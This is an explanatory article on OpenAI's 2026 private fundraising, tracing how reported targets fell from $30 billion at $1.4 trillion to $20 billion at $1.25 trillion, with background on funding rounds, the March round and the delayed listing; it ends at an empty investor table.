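# How OpenAI's 2026 fundraising targets changed, from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion

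## How private funding rounds work, and OpenAI's position before September 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is not listed on any stock exchange, so it has to raise money from shareholders by selling new shares privately to investors it approaches itself. In September 2026 it began asking investors for about $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November it had lowered its targets to about $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation was still far above the $852 billion of its previous share sale, in March.

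### How a round fills

In a funding round, a private company sells newly issued shares to a group of investors on the same terms. The company first proposes an amount to raise and a price. Management shows prospective investors its accounts and forecasts in confidence, and usually looks for one or two of them to lead the round by negotiating terms that the others then accept. Investors pay a price per share, but people almost always quote the valuation, which is that price multiplied by the number of shares in the company.

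Every round has two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the company's valuation before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new investment. If a company with N shares raises M dollars by selling new shares at price p, its pre-money valuation is pN, its post-money valuation is pN + M, and the buyers own M/(pN + M) of the company. In OpenAI's March round, $730 billion pre-money plus $122 billion of new money made $852 billion post-money, and the new investors got 122/852 of the company, or about 14 percent. A company can therefore raise its post-money valuation just by selling more shares at an unchanged price. Press reports often don't specify which valuation they are giving, and in a round of this size the difference can exceed $100 billion.

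Investors judge the price partly against revenue. For a fast-growing company, they are often given annualized revenue, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. Even a business that has barely started can report it. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that its advertising trial had passed $100 million on this kind of measure in under six weeks. Six weeks at that rate would bring in about $12 million.

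An investor who likes the terms makes a commitment, a promise to put a stated sum into the round. Early commitments can change. An investor may discuss $500 million but settle on $200 million after reading the contract or after a bad week in the stock market. The commitment becomes binding when the investor signs a purchase agreement, though the agreement normally has closing conditions, which must be met before the investor has to pay. Meanwhile, the company decides each investor's allocation, the part of the round set aside for that investor. If investors want more shares than the company planned to sell, it can reduce allocations or sell more shares. If they want fewer, it can raise less money, lower the price, or keep the round open while it looks for more investors.

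A close is the point in a funding round when investors pay and the company issues their shares. Large rounds often have more than one. At the first close, the first group of investors completes its purchase while the round stays open to others. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), OpenAI's autumn round had reached its first close by Friday 6 November, with about $11 billion in the company's account, and people familiar with the deal expected the rest within weeks.

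The gap between closes can be long, and the later money can depend on a condition. In March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion was due at a first closing. Up to $30 billion more would follow if OpenAI restructured how its for-profit arm distributes returns. The deadline for restructuring was the end of that year or, in some circumstances, early the next. OpenAI restructured, and SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, almost nine months after the agreement.

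A "target" reported in the press is therefore not a very firm number. It is the amount or price a company was asking for when someone described the pitch to a reporter. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) collects the reports of late October, which are typical. The Financial Times had seen documents, while CNBC and Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the talks. OpenAI was still setting the final size, Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. Sources may also have an interest in talking, since a company gains from looking popular and an investor bargaining over the price gains if others seem reluctant.

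A company that sells shares to the American public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, normally on a Form S-1. The form contains the company's accounts and the risks to buyers, and the company is legally responsible for its contents. Investors in a private round get confidential papers instead, so outsiders have no document to check a reported target against. The company also receives no money until a close, so a report that OpenAI "is raising $30 billion" does not mean it has received any of it.

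A down round is one in which a company sells shares for less than buyers paid in its previous round. OpenAI lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but a round at the new target would not be a down round, because its last investors bought shares at a valuation well below $1.25 trillion.

### The March 2026 round

OpenAI's valuation had risen quickly over eighteen months. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists $6.6 billion raised at $157 billion post-money in October 2024 and $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025. A secondary sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, the figure The Decoder (2026) compares with the next valuation. In a secondary sale, existing shareholders sell their own shares, so the company receives no money.

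In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported early talks at $830 billion, the first price to appear in the press for OpenAI's next round (Fortune, 2025). On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at $730 billion pre-money (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Adding the new money gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion, the figure in the Bloomberg story that Yahoo Finance carried, *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*. The price probably did not fall by $100 billion between December and February, because if the $830 billion was also post-money, the price hardly changed.

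The round stayed open after February for financial investors, meaning funds that buy shares for the return and have no other business with the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI expected about $10 billion from these investors by the end of March. They invested about $12 billion. OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion at $852 billion post-money, up from $840 billion only because it sold more shares at the price set in February. In the autumn, by contrast, both the fundraising target and the proposed valuation fell.

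Three companies supplied nine tenths of the total. Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). All three also did business with OpenAI. OpenAI runs most of its models on Nvidia's chips and works with SoftBank on data centers. As part of the February deal, it also agreed to expand its cloud computing contracts with Amazon, which could total $100 billion over eight years, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

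Other investors provided the remaining $12 billion. They included SoftBank's co-leads: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the private equity firm TPG, and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. Microsoft also invested, as did nineteen other institutions that OpenAI named, including BlackRock, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital. Individuals contributed more than $3 billion of the $12 billion through OpenAI's first retail offering, the part of a round that a company sells to wealthy or ordinary people through banks. The $12 billion is a more useful precedent than $122 billion for how much OpenAI could raise from investors who were not also its suppliers.

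OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", and it had not yet received a large part of it. SoftBank was to pay its $30 billion in three equal instalments, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon owed $15 billion on 31 March. A separate letter, which Amazon disclosed to the SEC in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), covered another $35 billion in shares. Amazon could buy those shares at any time, but it had to buy them only if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States. That obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

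Of the $122 billion, $20 billion was scheduled for later payment and $35 billion depended on conditions, so OpenAI can have received at most $67 billion by the time the round closed. It may have received less, because its announcements give no payment dates for Nvidia's $30 billion.

In the event Amazon and SoftBank had both paid in full by 1 October:

| Date of payment (2026) | Investor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
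| By 31 March | Amazon | $15 billion |
| 1 April | SoftBank | $10 billion |
| April to June | Amazon | $13.7 billion |
| 1 July | SoftBank | $10 billion |
| July | Amazon | $21.3 billion |
| 1 October | SoftBank | $10 billion |

It is unclear why Amazon paid so early. OpenAI had not listed, and Amazon gave no reason when it disclosed the payments on 31 July, PYMNTS reported. Amazon redacted the milestone in the public copy of the agreement. GeekWire found another possible trigger in the contract. Once OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, it could send Amazon a notice requiring it to buy everything left. OpenAI had filed confidentially by early June, but Amazon's deadline was the later of four weeks after the notice and five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, which it had not done. Either OpenAI met the secret milestone or Amazon chose to pay before it had to.

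SoftBank paid with borrowed money. It funded the April and July payments with a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term funds arrive, according to its announcements *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It sold bonds to fund the October payment and had repaid the bridge loan by November, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Its total investment in OpenAI then stood at $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent of the company. That percentage is consistent with the size of the round, since SoftBank had owned about 11 percent in December, the new shares diluted that to roughly 9.4 percent, and its $30 billion bought another 3.5 percentage points.

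SoftBank made all three payments at the February price, so its last $10 billion bought shares at $730 billion pre-money on 1 October, when OpenAI was already pitching other investors at $1.4 trillion. A valuation is what one group of investors agreed to on one date, and it can be months out of date by the time they pay.

### The postponed listing

The usual next step for a company of this size is an initial public offering, or IPO, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. An IPO lets pension funds, index funds and ordinary savers invest, which they cannot easily do in a private round. OpenAI had been preparing for one since at least the autumn of 2025. According to Fortune, Reuters reported that October that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had a 2027 listing in mind, with a filing perhaps late in 2026 and a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said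 on a podcast that December that he was "0%" excited to run a public company.

By May 2026, Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to go public in the fourth quarter of that year, while Friar wanted to wait until 2027. This account comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, which took it from Gizmodo, and what Altman and Friar said later does not fully match it.

On 8 June, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had submitted a draft S-1. A confidential submission lets SEC staff review a company's filing before it becomes public, and does not commit the company to listing. OpenAI wrote that it had not decided on timing and that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. That week Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to a report by The Information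 cited in The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'* (2026).

In August Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC got the remarks from two people familiar with them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. In September Altman all but ruled out an earlier listing. Dina quotes him as saying, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." The two statements are compatible, since 2027 may be a better time. Together they meant that OpenAI could not count on money from the stock market before the new year, and perhaps not for many months after that.

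OpenAI could not count on much more money from the March round either. Amazon had finished paying by the end of July, and SoftBank's last installment was due on 1 October. Any more money from shareholders before an IPO would have to come from another private round, which OpenAI began discussing with investors in September. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that the company was pitching it as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible listing, Dina reports. Calling the round opportunistic implies that OpenAI could have done without the money, which is hard to reconcile with what it told investors in February, that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

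## The amount and price OpenAI sought, September to December 2026

OpenAI's autumn round went through six reported stages between mid-September and the start of December 2026. The price rose and then fell, and in November investors paid slightly more than the first reported price.

| Date (2026) | Amount | Valuation | Status | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 September | – | About $1.2 trillion | Early talks | Bloomberg or the Financial Times (accounts differ) |
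| 29 September | At least $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion | Early talks, no term sheet signed | Bloomberg and The Information |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Signatures wanted by 30 October | CNBC, with Bloomberg and the Financial Times |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Deadline day; some investors had reduced commitments | Financial Times |
| 6 November | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Paid at the first close | Bloomberg, then Reuters |
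| 1 December | Up to $20 billion, including the $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Time to commit extended | Financial Times |

### The price rises to $1.4 trillion

People familiar with the matter said investors had started preliminary talks about a round valuing OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI拟以超1.2万亿美元估值进行新一轮融资* (2026), a Chinese digest of reports in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. They said the price could change over the following months, and that whether a round happened at all would depend on OpenAI's plans for a listing. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* put the possible valuation at "$1.2 trillion or more". *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), published on 16 September, reported that investors had offered $1.2 trillion but the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

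It is unclear which outlet had the story first. Bloomberg later referred to its own report of the $1.2 trillion talks, published on 15 September. *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (Hilotin, 2026) credits the Financial Times. Reuters also attributed the news to the Financial Times, so its story was not a second confirmation, although Hilotin describes it as independent. Much of the coverage of this round is similar, with dozens of articles based on a handful of original reports.

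On 29 September Bloomberg reported more ambitious terms, with OpenAI seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion before the new money (carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources called it a bridge round that would give OpenAI capital in place of an IPO. Altman told Bloomberg TV the same day that OpenAI wanted to adjust to a new level of AI capability "without the pressure of being a newly public company", and that he expected investors to be patient.

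The price had gone up by $200 billion, or 17 percent, in two weeks. One person told Bloomberg that investors were leading the demand and that OpenAI's revenue was growing strongly. Earlier accounts also described investors approaching the company, but at $1.2 trillion, and these reports do not name anyone who was willing to pay $1.4 trillion. The Information, which also reported the talks on 29 September, found that no investor had yet signed a term sheet, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal before lawyers draft the contract, so without one $1.4 trillion was only an asking price.

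OpenAI's asking price lasted about three weeks. On 21 October, *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) still cited a Reuters report that the company was seeking around $30 billion, which could take its valuation above $1.4 trillion.

### Eight days at $30 billion and $1.25 trillion

The next day, Thursday 22 October, CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, again excluding the new money. The Financial Times reported that some investors had pushed back on $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg put the reduction at $150 billion.

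OpenAI was apparently accepting a lower price so that it could still raise the amount it wanted. This makes sense if investors want the shares but find them too expensive, because a fund that refuses to buy at $1.4 trillion may well buy at $1.25 trillion. It works less well if investors have concerns other than price, or if the market falls while they are deciding.

The amount had probably become less certain too. In September, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was seeking "at least" $30 billion. CNBC now reported "up to" $30 billion, and OpenAI had not settled the final size. This is weak evidence of a change, because the two outlets may have talked to different people who worded it differently. Still, if OpenAI had been confident of raising more than $30 billion, it would have had little reason to let people describe that figure as a maximum.

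### The deadline of 30 October

Dina, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI also told investors on 22 October that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, which made the deadline Friday 30 October. OpenAI was in a hurry because its rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was about to list its shares, probably in mid-November. According to Kitson's summary of the Reuters report, OpenAI wanted the money before Anthropic's public accounts made the two companies easy to compare.

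AI shares fell in the week before the deadline, and some investors decided to invest less than they had planned.

That Friday, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target by a third, from $30 billion to about $20 billion. The valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion. The newspaper also reported that the first close would probably bring in less than $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

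OpenAI planned to sell more shares afterwards to wealthy individuals, through a retail offering at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026), published the next day, describes this as an additional offer that might help OpenAI reach its goal.

OpenAI had secured $11 billion and was unlikely to raise the other $9 billion of its $20 billion target from individuals alone. In March it had raised a little over $3 billion from individuals, at a much lower price and when it was raising more than anyone expected. To reach $20 billion, it needed either about three times as much from individuals as in March or several billion dollars more from funds that had missed the deadline or held back.

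The $20 billion target first came from the Financial Times alone. Reuters relayed the report on 31 October, and neither OpenAI nor the investors Reuters contacted responded immediately. A week later, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, wrote that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion on top of its first $11 billion, which also comes to $20 billion. This is independent evidence for the new target only if the $9 billion came from Bloomberg's sources and not from subtracting $11 billion from the $20 billion already reported.

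### Promised money and paid money

The figure of $11 billion appears in reports from both 31 October and 6 November, but it means something different in each.

On 31 October, the $11 billion that EconoTimes described as secured had been committed but not yet received. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as Dina quotes them, said OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted. That means less than $15 billion, which is consistent with $11 billion, and "raised" must mean "promised" here.

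Deutscher reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November. Reuters then confirmed the amount and the $1.25 trillion valuation with its own source in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Two investors also told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part.

The two $11 billion figures are almost certainly the same money, first promised and then paid, so adding them would count it twice. The investors who had committed by the deadline seem to have paid despite what was happening to AI shares, but OpenAI seems to have added almost nothing in the following week. Both figures are rounded, so the total could have changed by a few hundred million dollars without affecting them. A new investor could also have replaced one that dropped out.

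The first close brought in 55 percent of the reduced target and 37 percent of the original $30 billion. The forecast of "less than $20 billion" was correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean about $17 or $18 billion.

OpenAI got this part of the money before Anthropic listed later in November. It had not got the rest by then, although Deutscher had written on 6 November that the round could nearly double over the coming weeks.

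### The round in December

On Tuesday 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to fill the round and had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, which cited six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI was now seeking "as much as" $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion in the first close. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) also describes the round as extended.

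So the reported total had not changed in a month. The $11 billion counts only the first close, however, and new investors may since have committed money that they had yet to pay. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) lists SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia among the companies expected to contribute. But the investors who spoke to Reuters said SoftBank had already taken part in the first close, so its inclusion may not mean any new money.

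The plan to sell to individuals also looked doubtful. According to Faisal, a financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest in the round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, also attributes the remark about clients to one adviser, but Kitson attributes it to "certain advisers". One adviser's clients are a small sample, and other banks may have done better. But OpenAI had been counting on such buyers since October to help make up the difference.

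Some analysts thought OpenAI might have to go below $1.25 trillion unless markets improved, according to Kitson. Reports published up to 2 December indicated that it had not. Another cut would be harder than the one in October, when nobody had paid yet. Investors in the first close bought at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and investors in the same round normally get the same terms. OpenAI would probably have to compensate them, or end this round and start another at a lower price.

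OpenAI also has limited time to raise the money. The Financial Times now puts the listing in the first half of 2027, and money meant to fund a company until its IPO is of little use afterward. Investors who are unsure about the price can wait a few months and buy shares on the stock exchange, when they will have audited accounts to read and be free to sell.

Some of the December coverage is misleading about the sequence of events. Kitson's headline presents the cut in OpenAI's target to $20 billion as new, but the company had made it by 30 October. The reports up to 2 December describe two cuts, one to the price and one to the amount. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) says OpenAI could not "meet demand" at the original terms, which would mean that investors wanted more shares than it was selling, when in fact they wanted fewer.

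### Conflicting accounts of the opening terms

Reports disagree about how much OpenAI originally wanted and at what price, so they also disagree about how far it retreated. The effect on the price cut is considerable:

| Opening valuation | Where it comes from | Change to reach $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg, 29 September | Down $150 billion (11 percent) |
| At least $1.4 trillion | Financial Times, 1 December | Down $150 billion or more |
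| $1.5 trillion | Two investors quoted by Reuters, 6 November | Down $250 billion (17 percent) |

The figure of about $1.4 trillion has the best support. Bloomberg published it while OpenAI was pitching the round and used it again in October, when it reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking by $150 billion.

OpenAI may have named "at least $1.4 trillion" as a minimum, hoping that competition between investors would push the price up. In that case the cut was at least $150 billion, and its true size depends on how much more OpenAI was hoping for. Some of the variation between reports may also come from whether the valuation includes the new money. Adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives $1.43 trillion, which a reporter could fairly describe as "above" $1.4 trillion, Kitson's wording in October, or "north of" it, Landymore's in December.

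The new money was far too small to explain the gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, but timing might explain it. If OpenAI thought in mid-September that it was worth $1.5 trillion, as Dina wrote at the time, it may have tried that price on a few investors before approaching a wider group at $1.4 trillion. Both figures would then be right, and OpenAI would have lowered its price by $100 billion before the first reported cut. This is plausible, but the only evidence is one September article and what two investors recalled after the price had come down. An investor who has just bought at $1.25 trillion also has some reason to remember a high starting price, because it makes the purchase look like a better bargain.

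The Straits Times seems to have reported the valuation in the September talks as over 1.5 trillion, rather than US$1.2 trillion. At the exchange rate the newspaper was using that month, US$1.2 trillion was about 1.54 trillion Singapore dollars, so the higher figure is not evidence that OpenAI asked for a valuation of US$1.5 trillion.

The reported price rose by $50 billion, or about 4 percent, from $1.2 trillion in the first reports in mid-September to $1.25 trillion in the last. If investors began at $1.2 trillion, OpenAI made most of the concessions. The price ended up a quarter of the way from the investors' figure to OpenAI's if the company began at $1.4 trillion, and a sixth of the way if it began at $1.5 trillion.

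Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking "at least" $30 billion, but the two investors told Reuters that the original target was "up to" $30 billion. If $30 billion was a minimum, OpenAI cut its target by at least $10 billion, or at least a third. If it was a maximum, the company might have been content with, say, $25 billion, and the cut to $20 billion would have been only a fifth. Bloomberg's wording is probably the better guide to September, because the investors were speaking in November, when "up to $30 billion" had been circulating for two weeks, and they may have been remembering the October terms.

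The later target has the same ambiguity. It was "about" $20 billion at the end of October but "as much as" $20 billion in December, so OpenAI may have been prepared to accept less by then.

Going by the round figures, OpenAI cut the amount it sought by a third and the valuation by between 11 and 17 percent. The range reflects the different opening valuations that Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times reported.

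## What the change in valuation meant for investors

OpenAI's lower valuation gave investors about 12 percent more shares for every dollar they put in. But because the company also cut the amount it wanted to raise, it offered them a smaller total stake than it had in September.

### How much of the company was for sale

The new investors' share of the company is the new money divided by the post-money valuation. For the September offer, that gives:

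$30 billion ÷ ($1,400 billion + $30 billion) = 2.1 percent

The table shows the same calculation for the later offers and for the money OpenAI received at the first close. The calculations assume that every valuation is pre-money.

| | New money | Pre-money | Post-money | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September offer | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.43 trillion | 2.1% |
| Offer after the price cut | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.28 trillion | 2.3% |
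| Offer after both cuts | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.27 trillion | 1.6% |
| First close | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.261 trillion | 0.9% |

On its own, the price cut of about 11 percent would have diluted OpenAI's existing shareholders only slightly. To raise $30 billion at the lower price, the company would have had to issue 12 percent more shares, worth about $3 billion. After the second cut, it was trying to sell about 25 percent fewer shares than in September, despite the lower price.

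If the starting valuation is taken as $1.5 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, investors got 20 percent more shares per dollar. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, a Chinese news brief from 6 November, also gives the starting valuation as up to $1.5 trillion.

The size of the round has little immediate effect on a single investor's stake. Someone who put in $100 million at $1.25 trillion would own about 0.0078 percent of OpenAI if it raised $30 billion and 0.0079 percent if it raised $20 billion. But the smaller round would give the company $10 billion less to spend, and if it later had to sell more shares to make up the difference, that investor's percentage would shrink.

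The $1.25 trillion valuation was based on the sale of a small fraction of OpenAI's shares. The $11 billion that investors paid on 6 November bought less than 1 percent of the company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a social media post of 12 November that attributes the $15 billion figure to CNBC, which would raise the stake to 1.2 percent. The post is thin evidence, and the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion on 1 December, though CNBC may have been counting promises as well as payments. On either figure, the valuation is the price per share that a small group of investors paid, multiplied by the total number of shares. OpenAI could not have sold the whole company at that price in November, when it was having trouble selling 1.6 percent of it.

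### Whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money

The $1.4 trillion valuation in September was pre-money, but sources disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion figure was pre-money or post-money. CNBC described it as pre-money on 22 October, according to both Dina and 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). But *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), published on 2 November by the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, cites the Financial Times for a post-money valuation.

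Whether $1.25 trillion is the pre-money or post-money valuation makes little difference. If it is post-money and OpenAI raises $20 billion, the pre-money valuation is $1.23 trillion. The new investors would then own 1.60 percent of the company instead of 1.57 percent, and the price would have fallen 12 percent since September instead of 11 percent. Confusing the two valuations would produce an error of less than 2 percent, compared with about 17 percent in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion.

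The pre-money reading is probably right. CNBC explicitly described the valuation as pre-money while OpenAI was still negotiating, and Bloomberg's figure of $150 billion for the cut compares the two valuations on the same basis only if both exclude the new money. HedgeCo.Net's story is a short digest of other outlets' reporting, and its writer could easily have mislabeled the valuation. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed the basis when it reduced the amount. A person familiar with the deal said at the time that its terms could still change.

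### Was it almost a down round?

OpenAI was not close to a down round, even though it lowered its target valuation by $150 billion and still could not find enough investors.

Comparing the new pre-money valuation with the previous round's post-money valuation shows how far the share price has moved, because both cover the same shares, those that existed after March and before the autumn sale. Young (2026), in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*, calculates the increase from March's $852 billion to $1.25 trillion as 47 percent. The increase would have been 64 percent at $1.4 trillion, and it was 44 percent if the $1.25 trillion is a post-money figure.

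OpenAI would have had to cut its asking price by another 32 percent to reach a down round. The October cut closed only about a quarter of the gap between the September asking price and the March price.

The 47 percent increase in valuation probably slightly overstates the rise in the share price. Technology companies regularly issue stock to employees, so OpenAI may well have had more shares in October than in March. If the number had grown by 3 percent, for example, the price per share would have risen by 42 percent. The price would still have risen with any plausible number of new employee shares.

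OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has publicly given roughly the same figure. At the end of October the company had still not confirmed the round, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reports that about a week later Friar described the round's valuation as almost one and a half times that of the March round. This is better than most evidence of the price because it comes from a named executive, but it doesn't settle whether the $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation. The new valuation is 1.47 times March's $852 billion if the $1.25 trillion already includes the $20 billion of new money, and 1.49 times if it doesn't, and Friar's description fits both.

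Investors who bought in March made a large gain on paper, though a smaller one than OpenAI's asking price had suggested. At the price investors paid in the first close, the shares SoftBank had bought for $10 billion five weeks earlier were worth about $14.7 billion. At $1.4 trillion, they would have been worth $16.4 billion. SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in total, and its stake of about 13 percent is worth roughly $160 billion at the new price, some $20 billion less than at the old asking price. That difference isn't a real loss, since there is no sign that anyone ever agreed to pay $1.4 trillion.

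A secondary sale in October 2025 also set a price for OpenAI's stock. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation to buyers including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*). Those buyers gained less than the 2.5-fold rise in valuation to $1.25 trillion, because part of the increase is cash that later investors put in. The share price rose by about 46 percent between that sale and the March round ($500 billion to $730 billion pre-money), and by another 47 percent from March to the autumn. That makes it about 2.1 times as high as in the October sale, before allowing for any other shares OpenAI issued in between.

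A similar sale between March and September at a valuation above $1.25 trillion would have left its buyers with a loss on paper, even though the autumn round still wouldn't count as a down round. PitchBook, which sells data on private markets, was using a much lower valuation in the middle of the year. Its *OpenAI* (2026) gives the company 4.53 points on an in-house measure of business quality and a price of $188 billion per point, which comes to March's $852 billion. PitchBook also interpreted the postponed listing as a sign that the stock market would have valued OpenAI at less than $1 trillion, though OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. If PitchBook is right, buyers in the autumn paid at least a quarter more than the stock market would have paid a few months earlier.

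These newer investors bear the risk of a fall in price. Faisal reports that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. If OpenAI completes the $20 billion round and then lists at $1 trillion, before counting any money raised in the listing, the autumn investors would lose 21 percent, while investors from March would still be up 16 percent. The autumn investors would break even only at $1.27 trillion, because the valuation at the listing would include the $20 billion of shares they bought as well as the older shares.

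### Terms other than the price

An investor worried about a low listing price can ask for protection instead of a lower valuation. Such protection is common enough in late private rounds that a headline valuation can be misleading without the contract terms.

The usual protection is a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company or it closes down. If investors put in $20 billion for 1.57 percent of OpenAI and another company then bought it for $800 billion, their percentage would entitle them to $12.6 billion. With a standard preference they would take $20 billion, and the other shareholders would divide the rest. A share with this right is worth more than one without it. The headline valuation therefore overstates what the whole company is worth, because it applies the price of the protected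 shares to every share, including the unprotected ones that employees typically hold.

A liquidation preference normally disappears when a company goes public, because the protected shares convert into ordinary ones. If the company hopes to list within months, a guarantee tied to the IPO price would therefore be worth more to investors. Under such a guarantee, if OpenAI listed at a share price 20 percent below what the autumn investors paid, it would have to give them 25 percent more shares to make up the loss. For a $20 billion investment, the extra shares would be worth $4 billion, and issuing them would dilute the other shareholders by that amount.

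An investor with a guarantee is in effect buying both a share and an insurance policy. If the insurance accounts for a tenth of the price, a $1.25 trillion valuation implies that the shares alone are worth about $1.13 trillion.

It is unclear whether investors in OpenAI's round have either protection, because the purchase agreement is confidential. The price cut is weak evidence against a generous guarantee, since a company can often keep its headline valuation by offering better protection, and OpenAI instead lowered its valuation by $150 billion. But it could have done both, particularly for the largest investors. OpenAI's S-1, once published, should describe the rights attached to each class of share, including any adjustment at the listing.

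Dina reports that, according to one person who spoke to CNBC, OpenAI was negotiating a deal for more computing capacity from the United Arab Emirates while investors from the country were negotiating to put money into the round. It isn't clear from the reports whether the two negotiations depended on each other. If the same investors, or others close to them, stand to profit from the computing deal, they may be willing to pay more for the shares than a fund that gets only the shares. The March round raised the same problem on a larger scale, since most of its money came from OpenAI's suppliers and business partners.

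Individuals who buy later at the same valuation as the funds may not get the same deal. Banks usually charge for access to a private offering, and a 2 percent fee would raise the effective valuation to $1.275 trillion. Individual buyers also tend to have less information than a large fund and little power to negotiate protections. Their one advantage is deciding later, when they can see how AI shares have done since the first close and whether the funds filled their part of the round.

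## Which investors put in less, and who led the round

People familiar with OpenAI's autumn round expected investors from the United Arab Emirates to contribute the most, several billion dollars. SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion in March, was discussing an investment of only a few hundred million. No named investor is reported to have withdrawn.

OpenAI has not published a list of investors for this round, so the information in the last two columns of the table comes from unnamed sources. It is current as of 2 December.

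| Investor | Earlier investment | Reported for this round | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
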